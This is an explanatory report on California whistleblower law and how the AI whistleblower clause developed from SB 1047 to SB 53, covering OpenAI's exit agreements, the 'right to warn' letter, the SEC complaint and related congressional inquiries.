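# The AI whistleblower clause in California law, from SB 1047 to SB 53

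## California whistleblower law before the AI bills

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, is a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower clause forbids those companies from punishing certain employees who report a risk of catastrophe. An earlier version of the clause appeared in SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed a year earlier. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the clause changed repeatedly between the first draft of SB 1047 and the final text of SB 53.

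A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger, usually at their own workplace. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate by dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing that person. Lawyers call a report covered by such a law a protected disclosure. These laws differ in whom they protect, what those people may report, to whom they may report it, and what remedy they have if the employer retaliates. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, examines the enacted law along nearly the same lines in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Almost every change that legislators made to the AI clause affected at least one of these four points.

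### Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code

The California Legislature enacted the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, in 1984. At first it protected only employees who reported to a government or law enforcement agency. In 2003, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, legislators added a civil penalty and protected workers who refuse to take part in illegal acts. In 2013 they extended the section to reports made inside the company. Justice Liu recounts this history in his opinion for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023).

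*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024), as in force in early 2024, protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The employee may take that information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. They may also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The section does not list journalists or the general public as permitted recipients.

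The employee's belief must be reasonable, but it need not be correct. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), the model jury instruction for these cases, collects the relevant rulings. An employee does not have to name the law that they think the employer has broken. Motive is irrelevant, so an employee who reports out of a grudge is still protected. An employee who refuses to take part in an activity, rather than reporting it, is protected only if the court finds that the activity would actually have broken the law.

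In the Kolla's case, a nightclub owner fired a bartender who complained that he owed her wages for three shifts. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing, since the owner already knew about the wages. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a report to someone who already knows of the violation still counts as a disclosure. This matters in any company where the managers who hear a complaint also made the decision it concerns.

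In court, the employee must first show that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, also lists reinstatement and lost wages. LawAI considers the penalty meagre for companies of the size that SB 53 regulates, and sees the damages a worker can win by suing as a stronger deterrent. Those damages can be substantial. A Riverside County jury awarded $794,000 to Shawn Bennett, an IT worker, although the award was overturned on appeal.

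Section 1102.5 makes an exception for employers who act against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI developer could plausibly claim that much of what a safety researcher knows, such as training methods or unpublished test results, is a trade secret. The developer and the researcher would then have to argue over how far the exception extends.

### Contractors

Bennett lost his award because of a dispute over whether he was an employee. He worked on the IT help desk of the Rancho California Water District, which classed him as an independent contractor. In June 2012 he told a supervisor that the district had misclassified him and should treat him as an employee. In August the district ended his contract. The trial judge relied on an earlier ruling about Bennett's pension and kept most of the evidence about his status from the jury. In *Bennett v. Rancho Cal.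 Water Dist.* (2019), the California Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that section 1102.5 requires an employment relationship, which the worker must prove.

A company's label for a worker does not settle whether that worker is an employee. The official digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 997* (2020) describes the "ABC test", which treats a paid worker as an employee under the Labor Code unless the hirer shows, among other things, that the worker is free from its control. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for a single company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees.

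Section 1102.5 also applies to some companies that use workers from a staffing agency. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Non-Direct Hires* warns businesses that they can be legally responsible when an agency retaliates against a whistleblower. But the definition behind that rule excludes salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime pay, and many people who test AI models for a living are probably in that group.

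Genuine contractors therefore had no protection under the section. This is a serious gap for AI because developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

### Dangers that break no law

Under the Judicial Council's jury instruction, the law protects employees who disclose a policy only if they reasonably believe that it violates a statute, rule or regulation. Believing the policy to be "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like" is not enough.

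Suppose an engineer at an AI company in early 2024 tests a model before its release and finds that it will coach an untrained user through producing a dangerous pathogen. Her manager wants to keep to the release date, so she writes to the Attorney General, and the company fires her. Her facts are correct and the danger is real, but no statute forbids the company to release such a model, and she knows that. Her claim under section 1102.5 fails, regardless of how many people the model might help to kill, because she had no reasonable cause to believe that she was reporting a violation.

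The engineer's position would be stronger if the company had lied to customers by advertising that the model refuses all such requests. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent business practices, so an engineer who reported the false promise could reasonably believe that she was reporting a violation. Because her protection would depend on the false promise, a company that had made no promise would be in a safer legal position, even if it released the same model.

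Other states had at least partly closed this gap. LawAI points to New York, where the law also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. California's closest equivalent, the item on unsafe working conditions in the Labor Commissioner's notice, concerns only the safety of employees. It would have protected the engineer if she had reported a hazard such as a blocked fire exit in her own building.

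There is a reasonable case for tying whistleblower protection to violations of law. A statute gives a court a definite standard, whereas a general right to report bad decisions would make every dispute over company policy a potential lawsuit. In a passage quoted by the Judicial Council, the Court of Appeal warned that treating ordinary personnel complaints as whistleblowing would draw courts into "micromanaging employment practices". Legislators who want to protect reports of danger have to define how grave the danger must be and how sure of it the worker must be. Much of the drafting of the AI bills went into those definitions.

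### The Attorney General's hotline

California Labor Code section 1102.7 requires the state Attorney General to run a whistleblower hotline. It takes calls from anyone with information about possible violations of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. The Attorney General refers each call to the appropriate authority "for review and possible investigation". During the initial review, officials must keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential.

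*Dropping a Dime in California* (2010), a post on a corporate law blog, describes a call to the number. A recorded message said that callers could take retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner, and that a staff member could help anyone who needed to know where to report a violation.

The hotline is a referral service. The engineer or a contractor could call it, but neither would gain any protection beyond what section 1102.5 already gave them. The Attorney General's staff would also need to find an agency with power over the release of AI models. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still described a "lack of comprehensive regulatory oversight" of how companies develop large models.

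### Contracts that forbid reporting

Contracts, as well as fear of dismissal, keep workers quiet. Many workers have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal specified information, or a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. By early 2024, California had made many of these promises unenforceable to the extent that they covered illegal conduct.

Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to adopt or enforce any policy that prevents employees from reporting a suspected violation to the authorities. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, describes limits on contract terms that would stop a person from testifying about the other party's criminal conduct or sexual harassment when called by a court, agency or legislature. The Government Code went further and, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 331 (Leyva)* explains, barred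 employers from making workers sign away, as a condition of a job or in exchange for a raise, the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. Any such agreement was unenforceable.

SB 331, the Silenced No More Act, took effect on 1 January 2022. The California Civil Rights Department, in *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022), credited the #MeToo movement with this act and a series of related laws. Akin Gump's *California Expands Prohibition on Certain Nondisclosure and Non-Disparagement Clauses* notes that the act also covers separation agreements. An employer who wants a non-disparagement clause must now add a sentence preserving the employee's freedom to discuss harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Perkins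 Coie.

In practice, broadly worded confidentiality agreements remained in use. Marcie Hamilton, a director at the e-cigarette company Juul, had signed one that treated as confidential anything whose disclosure "could be detrimental to the interests of the Company". When Juul dismissed her in 2019, she lost a bonus and a first portion of equity because she refused to sign a severance agreement with a further non-disparagement clause. She sued under section 1102.5. In *Hamilton v. Juul Labs, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California at first dismissed that claim but let her try again with evidence of how Juul used its contracts. The court reasoned that a judge should read a contract as lawful where possible, so the agreement could be taken to cover only proprietary information. Outside court, that interpretation does little for a worker who believes the agreement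 means what it says.

The outcome was similar for Google's rules. In the California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Google Inc* (2020), workers alleged that the company's confidentiality policies prevented them from reporting violations of law to managers or the government. After a December 2021 hearing, the San Francisco Superior Court held in *Doe v. Google* that Google's confidentiality agreement was void, but on the ground that it worked as a ban on joining competitors. The judge declined at that stage to find the company's other policies unlawful on their face. Five of the seven versions of its communications policy included a sentence preserving the right to tell a government agency about violations of law.

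A departing engineer who had promised never to criticise her employer could therefore still report a crime. But none of these rules clearly released her from the promise if she wanted to report a dangerous but lawful product. This gap drew public attention in May 2024, when news outlets reported on OpenAI's exit agreements.

### How a California bill changes

A bill begins when a member of the Senate or the Assembly, the two houses of the Legislature, introduces it. Committees hold hearings on it, the full house takes a floor vote, and the other house repeats these steps. Members may amend the bill, and the Legislature publishes each amended version under its own date. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, which is called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. For example, Senator Connie Leyva introduced *Senate Bill No. 331* on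 8 February 2021. The Senate amended it on 15 April and the Assembly on 9 June and 16 August, and the governor approved it on 7 October.

Before a hearing, legislative staff write a committee analysis that explains the current version of the bill and lists its supporters and opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53, for a hearing on 8 April 2025, covers the 27 March version, names three sponsoring organisations and notes that no opposition had arrived in time. Judges also use these analyses to interpret statutes. To decide what "disclosing" means in section 1102.5, Liu consulted analyses from 1984, 2003 and 2013 and found that staff had used "report", "inform" and "complain" interchangeably. In Bennett's case, the California Court of Appeal accepted that courts may also consider earlier versions of a bill. A judge interpreting a phrase in SB 53 can therefore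 look at the words that legislators struck out.

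## The first whistleblower clause in SB 1047, February to May 2024

SB 1047 already contained a whistleblower clause when Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The clause protected AI developers' employees who told the Attorney General that their employer was breaking the bill's safety rules. News outlets first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May, so those agreements cannot explain why Wiener included the clause.

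SB 1047 grew out of SB 294, an outline that Senator Scott Wiener published in September 2023. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office described a framework under which AI labs would test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found. Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had published the outline early to gather feedback. The advocacy organisations Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they formally promoted it.

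As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to developers of a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or had similar performance. Wiener told Senate staff that the largest models of the time had probably used about a tenth as many operations.

The bill would have required developers to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could rule out the model having a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to help cause certain critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule it out would have to write and follow a safety protocol, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and test it after training. It could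 not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers would submit their certifications to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

### The clause as introduced

The clause forbade a developer from preventing an employee from disclosing information to the Attorney General, whether through a confidentiality agreement or a manager's order. It also forbade retaliation against an employee who made such a disclosure. In both cases, the employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was "out of compliance" with the safety duties, but as under section 1102.5, that belief did not have to be correct.

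The clause let employees seek a remedy under sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 of the Labor Code, which allow a worker to ask a court for a temporary injunction, such as an order that the company keep her in her job until the case ends. It also required developers to give "clear notice" of these rights and responsibilities to all staff working on covered models.

Finally, the Attorney General could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, after concluding that this would serve the public interest. The clause did not protect employees who went to journalists, so publication by the Attorney General was the only way it offered that a warning might reach the public. But a published complaint could identify the employee even without a name, because few people at a company may know the result of a particular safety test. Unlike the hotline statute, the clause did not require names to be kept confidential.

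Wiener amended the bill on 20 March, before its first hearing. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists the changes as his own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes the same prohibitions, notice and power to publish.

### What the clause added to existing law

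Most of this protection already existed. Section 1102.5 covers reports of suspected violations of state statutes, and SB 1047 would have been a state statute, so an employee who told the Attorney General about a breach of the bill's safety duties would have been protected even without the clause. The draft used the words "pursuant to" to present both prohibitions as applications of section 1102.5.

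Section 1102.5 was broader in some respects. It also covers reports to managers and other agencies, and it would have covered breaches of parts of SB 1047 that the clause left out, such as the rules for companies that rent out computing power. Employees would have kept this wider protection because the bill stated that its duties were in addition to those in other laws.

The bill's safety duties made a bigger difference than its whistleblower clause. The engineer with the pathogen warning had no claim in early 2024. If SB 1047 had been in force and had covered her company's model, releasing the model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would have been illegal, and section 1102.5 would have protected her if she reported the release.

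The bill would also have made some breaches of company policy illegal. Developers would have had to follow their own safety protocols, so an employee could have reported a violation of law if her team skipped a test the protocol required. Developers would also have had to certify under penalty of perjury that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, so an employee who believed her employer had knowingly lied in the certificate could have reported a suspected crime.

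These duties did not cover every danger, so the clause gave no new protection to a worker worried about a model too small and weak to count as a covered model, or about a harm much less severe than those in the bill. The clause also protected workers only if they suspected a breach of the safety duties. The California Legislature extended it to reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm only in later versions of the bill.

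The clause potentially raised the penalty for retaliation. Wiener had put it in the same chapter of the Business and Professions Code as the safety duties, and the Attorney General could sue over any violation of that chapter, which on a plain reading included retaliation. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of developing the covered model, excluding labour. For a model that cost $100 million, that would be $10 million, a thousand times the $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5. A developer would probably have argued that legislators intended such a penalty for unsafe models, not employment disputes. No court had the chance to decide, but the risk of a penalty that large might have made a company's lawyers more cautious about dismissing a safety researcher.

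Under SB 1047, reports would also have gone to the Attorney General, who had the power to act on them, rather than to a referral service. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a full shutdown, and the Frontier Model Division would have advised on possible violations.

### The first hearing and the industry's objections

The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 April. Its staff's 38-page analysis summarizes the whistleblower clause in one paragraph and explains it in one sentence. According to the committee, the clause was meant to have "those closest to the actual development of these models" bring violations to light.

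This reason was sensible because the bill relied so much on developers to assess themselves. A company would decide whether its own model was hazardous, choose the tests and certify the results. The bill required outside audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, objected and asked for independent audits or for the Frontier Model Division to have the power to conduct them. Without either, the state would have relied heavily on employees to tell it when a certificate was wrong.

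The staff did not consider whether section 1102.5 already served this purpose. Their summary of existing law covers the Department of Technology and the general duty to take ordinary care, but not whistleblowing. A year later, the Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis of SB 53 began its summary of existing law with the rules in section 1102.5. The whistleblower clause was one of the main parts of SB 53, but only a small part of SB 1047, which was about testing and liability.

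Nine organisations opposed the March version, most of them trade associations. No leading AI developer was on the list under its own name. The objections that the staff quoted were all about other parts of the bill:

- A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the computing threshold would soon be obsolete and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones.
- The coalition also claimed that developers could not train a model until they had shown it to be safe, and could not show it to be safe until they had trained it. The staff replied that this misread the bill, which let training go ahead under safeguards.
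- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the threats imaginary and predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies.

After the hearing, CalChamber (2024) called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) made the same argument about the federal government at the start of *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a joint letter of 8 May to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

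The clause was probably a low priority for these groups. It would have added little to the duties towards employees of a company that already had to comply with section 1102.5, while the rules on testing and release were new and potentially very expensive. The objections quoted at the hearing give no indication that industry pressure shaped the clause at this stage.

### The April amendments

The clause changed substantially in April. The Senate amended the bill on the 8th and the 16th. The later version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), makes two additions to the March clause.

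One change in the April text broadened the definition of "employee". It kept the meaning from section 1102.5 but added corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisors "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing hazardous capabilities of covered models". This took the clause well beyond existing law. Section 1102.5 does not protect genuine contractors, but under the April text a freelance red-teamer, or an academic who advised the company for free, could take test results to the Attorney General with protection against retaliation.

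The remedy for these people was less certain. The clause still referred them to the Labor Code sections that enforce section 1102.5. A judge would probably have let a contractor use those remedies, since the new definition would otherwise have achieved very little, but a developer could have contested this. The words "assessing, managing, or addressing" returned in SB 53 in 2025, where they had the opposite effect of limiting which employees the law protected.

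The other addition required developers to provide a reasonable process for employees, in the new broad sense, to report problems anonymously within the company. They could report non-compliance with the safety duties, or false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol. The developer then had to update the person at least monthly on the report's status and the company's response. It also had to keep a record of reports and responses, and share them at least quarterly with "nonconflicted" officers and directors. The bill did not define "nonconflicted", but the term presumably excluded executives with a stake in the matter, so that a manager who had ignored a warning could not keep it from the board.

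The channel had a lower threshold than the rest of the clause. An employee needed only to believe "in good faith" that something was wrong, while a disclosure to the Attorney General required reasonable cause. Good faith concerns the person's honesty, so a junior researcher with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel. The lower threshold makes sense because a mistaken warning does less damage when it stays inside the company.

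The ban on retaliation covered only disclosures to the Attorney General. If a company identified the sender of an anonymous internal report, an employee who had reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law could still rely on section 1102.5. Contractors, whom the April amendments had just added to the clause, had no such fallback, so they had more protection if they went straight to the state than if they first raised the problem with the company. That was an odd incentive to create alongside a new internal channel, and extending the ban to internal reports would have easily fixed it.

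The amendments also affected what would happen after a disclosure. The original bill required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that a developer was violating the law, and a convincing complaint from an employee might have been enough to trigger that duty. Under the version of 16 April, the Attorney General "may" sue after finding a violation. This allowed the state to investigate and set weak cases aside, but an employee who had risked her career to report a real violation could not count on a lawsuit.

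It is unclear who asked for the whistleblower additions. According to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told the Senate Governmental Organization Committee that he had agreed to amendments after an exchange with the Judiciary Committee's chair. The changes he listed first concerned safety guidance, jury instructions and developers' good-faith errors. In their analysis, the Judiciary staff had recommended clearer definitions and stronger oversight but had not suggested changing the whistleblower clause.

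### The Senate vote

Almost no senators opposed the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records votes of 9 to 0 in the Judiciary Committee and 11 to 0 in the Governmental Organization Committee. On 6 May the Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills until it can consider their costs together. The committee released the bill on 16 May by a vote of 5 to 0. The full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024).

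LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two Senate versions after the one of 16 April, dated 30 April and 16 May. The first reports on OpenAI's exit agreements appeared in the few days between the 16 May version and the floor vote, too late to affect the wording that the Senate approved. The Assembly could still change the clause, and in his open letter, dated the day before the vote, Wiener told the AI community that more than three months remained for feedback and amendments. The clause that went to the Assembly was written for current workers and did not mention people who had already left a company.

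## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter, May to July 2024

Employees leaving OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed this in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May, four days before the California Senate passed SB 1047. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team of safety researchers, had both resigned that week. Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned." Piper argued that the exit agreement explained why former employees said so little about their reasons for leaving.

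### What departing employees had to sign

The agreement Piper read contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement provisions. It barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then violated it, could lose all their vested equity.

Startups often pay their staff in equity, which is a stake in the company. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and employees then normally regard it as theirs. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, and equity often made up most of an employee's pay, so a departing researcher could lose millions of dollars.

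Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He wrote that he had left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When he refused, he believed he would lose his vested equity, which was worth a huge sum. OpenAI later said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who did not sign, so he may have kept his.

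Piper's second article for Vox, published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A termination letter gave employees 60 days to sign a "release of claims" if they wanted to keep their vested equity. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, so the name did not indicate a lifelong ban on criticism. In two cases Piper reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study it, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and learned that not signing "could impact your equity".

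Most people signed. When one consulted a lawyer instead, the company switched to threatening, in new documents, to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff who want to sell have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. He would still own his equity but might never be able to sell it. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it absolute discretion over who could sell. They also allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

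### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

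The leaked documents make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon's signature was on a termination letter that made equity conditional on signing. Altman had signed the founding documents, which included the powers over equity, on 10 April 2023. His signature does not prove that he knew about the terms, because executives can sign long documents without studying every clause. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who alleged that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The terms existed, but how much Altman knew about them remains disputed.

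OpenAI changed those terms within a week of the first article. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May to say it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement.

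This resolved much of the problem, but two sources of pressure remained. The release freed former employees from promises not to criticise OpenAI, but not from promises of confidentiality. OpenAI also did not promise to keep tender offers open to its critics. It told Piper only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change.

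### How a contract can deter without a court

A California court might well have refused to enforce parts of the agreement. Section 1102.5 already forbade employers to stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the authorities, and the Silenced No More Act required exit agreements to preserve the right to discuss unlawful conduct. A lawyer could also have argued that OpenAI gave employees nothing in return for their promise, since they had already earned the equity. But a contract like this can still deter people who never challenge it in court.

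Suppose the engineer with the pathogen warning has $2 million in vested equity and resigns from a company that uses such an agreement. She has seven days to find a lawyer who understands both employment law and startup equity. If she cannot, she has to guess whether the threat is valid, and signing looks like the safe choice.

Secrecy makes the threat of losing equity more effective once an employee has signed. Former colleagues are the people most likely to know whether the company has ever taken equity from a critic, but they have promised not to acknowledge that the agreement exists. Even if the company has never carried out the threat, as OpenAI said of itself, the employee has no safe way to find out.

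If she then publishes her warning, the company can leave her out of the next tender offer without suing her, and she would have to start the lawsuit herself. Even if she puts the chance of losing the equity at only one in ten, her expected loss is $200,000 before legal fees. The benefit of the warning would go almost entirely to other people. She might reasonably stay silent even if her lawyer told her she would probably win.

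According to Legal Dive, past cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets, show that an agreement can violate its whistleblower rules by discouraging people from contacting regulators, even if the employer never enforces it. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million over a confidentiality rule that made no exception for reports to the agency.

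Nobody can count the warnings that people did not give, so the effect of OpenAI's agreement is hard to measure. It clearly did not silence everyone, since Leike said publicly on the day of Piper's first article that he worried OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), current and former employees of leading AI companies asked the companies to let staff speak about risks. They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable while governments had no effective oversight of them.

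Thirteen people signed the letter. Seven were former OpenAI employees and four were current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. TIME reported the same total and the same split between companies, but the San Francisco Public Press later described Saunders's twelve co-signatories as former employees, although five were current staff. Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

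The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", a limit the engineer's case also illustrates, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They added that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

They asked companies to commit to four principles:

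1. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover a ban on tender offers as well as outright cancellation.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
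3. It would support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Once a good anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they should be free to go to the public.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. Employees could publish confidential information once they judged that the internal process had failed, and the company would probably disagree about when that had happened. The signatories tried to limit the danger by asking employees not to release confidential information unnecessarily. But they did not define a "risk-related" concern or say how serious one had to be. A statute would need to settle both points, which a voluntary commitment can leave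 open.

The requests went well beyond the clause the California Senate had passed two weeks earlier. That clause did not mention former employees or vested equity, and it did not protect anyone who went to the public.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Platformer also observed that the accusations published alongside the letter were thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little, but the signatories may also have had few specific incidents to report.

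Microsoft at first denied the Bing complaint but later acknowledged that it had tested GPT-4 with users in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model, as Warren and Trahan (2024) noted in a letter to Altman. This is a good example of what the signatories meant by unregulated risk. Skipping the board broke an internal safety procedure, but an employee who reported it would have struggled to name a law that the company had violated.

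### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, and on 1 July their lawyers wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. The Washington Post broke the story on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the Associated Press a copy of the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

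The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, summarised the allegations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Its agreements also allegedly required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to keep unlawful agreements secret, and to give up the financial rewards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowing.

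If accurate, the allegation about consent is the most serious of these, because an employee who has to ask permission before contacting a regulator reveals to the employer that a report is coming and who is making it. Piper had written about departing employees, but the complaint also concerned the contracts of current employees.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report, fine it for each improper agreement, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy. OpenAI had already begun to change its paperwork, but the lawyers still wanted penalties, partly as a signal to other AI companies.

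The SEC was a sensible place to complain about contracts because it had a rule on the subject and had fined companies for breaking it. It was much less suited to complaints about AI itself. An employee could report that OpenAI had misled investors about safety, but the SEC has no general authority to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Questions from the US Senate

On 22 July, five senators, including Schatz and Luján, wrote to Altman, mainly about safety testing and OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House. Whistleblower Network News noted that they also asked about employee agreements that might have suppressed reports to regulators.

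Kwon replied on 31 July. According to NDTV, he pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except in specific cases. According to Warren and Trahan's letter, he also described an "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, before Piper's reporting, on which staff could raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety. He added that OpenAI's employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and told employees that they could report to any government agency.

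These measures met part of the second request in the "right to warn" letter. But the signatories had asked for a verifiably anonymous process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. An employee who distrusts the company has little reason to trust its hotline unless someone outside can check how it works.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records. He asked for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A high number of requests would have shown that the consent requirement had practical effects, but a low number would have been harder to interpret because employees might have decided not to ask.

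A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. Their most useful question was which document governed if the handbook conflicted with an employee's signed agreement, because the handbook could permit reports to the government while the agreement required consent first.

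### Saunders's testimony

William Saunders, who had signed the "right to warn" letter, testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became the superalignment team, and had resigned that February. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He also said that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He argued that legislators would hear about such problems from insiders only if they provided "a clear point of contact" and legal protection.

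Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses to say more about whistleblowers. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Saunders described the agreement OpenAI gave every departing employee, the threat to their equity, and the ban on telling anyone they had signed. A former employee still bound by those terms would have violated them by giving the same answer.

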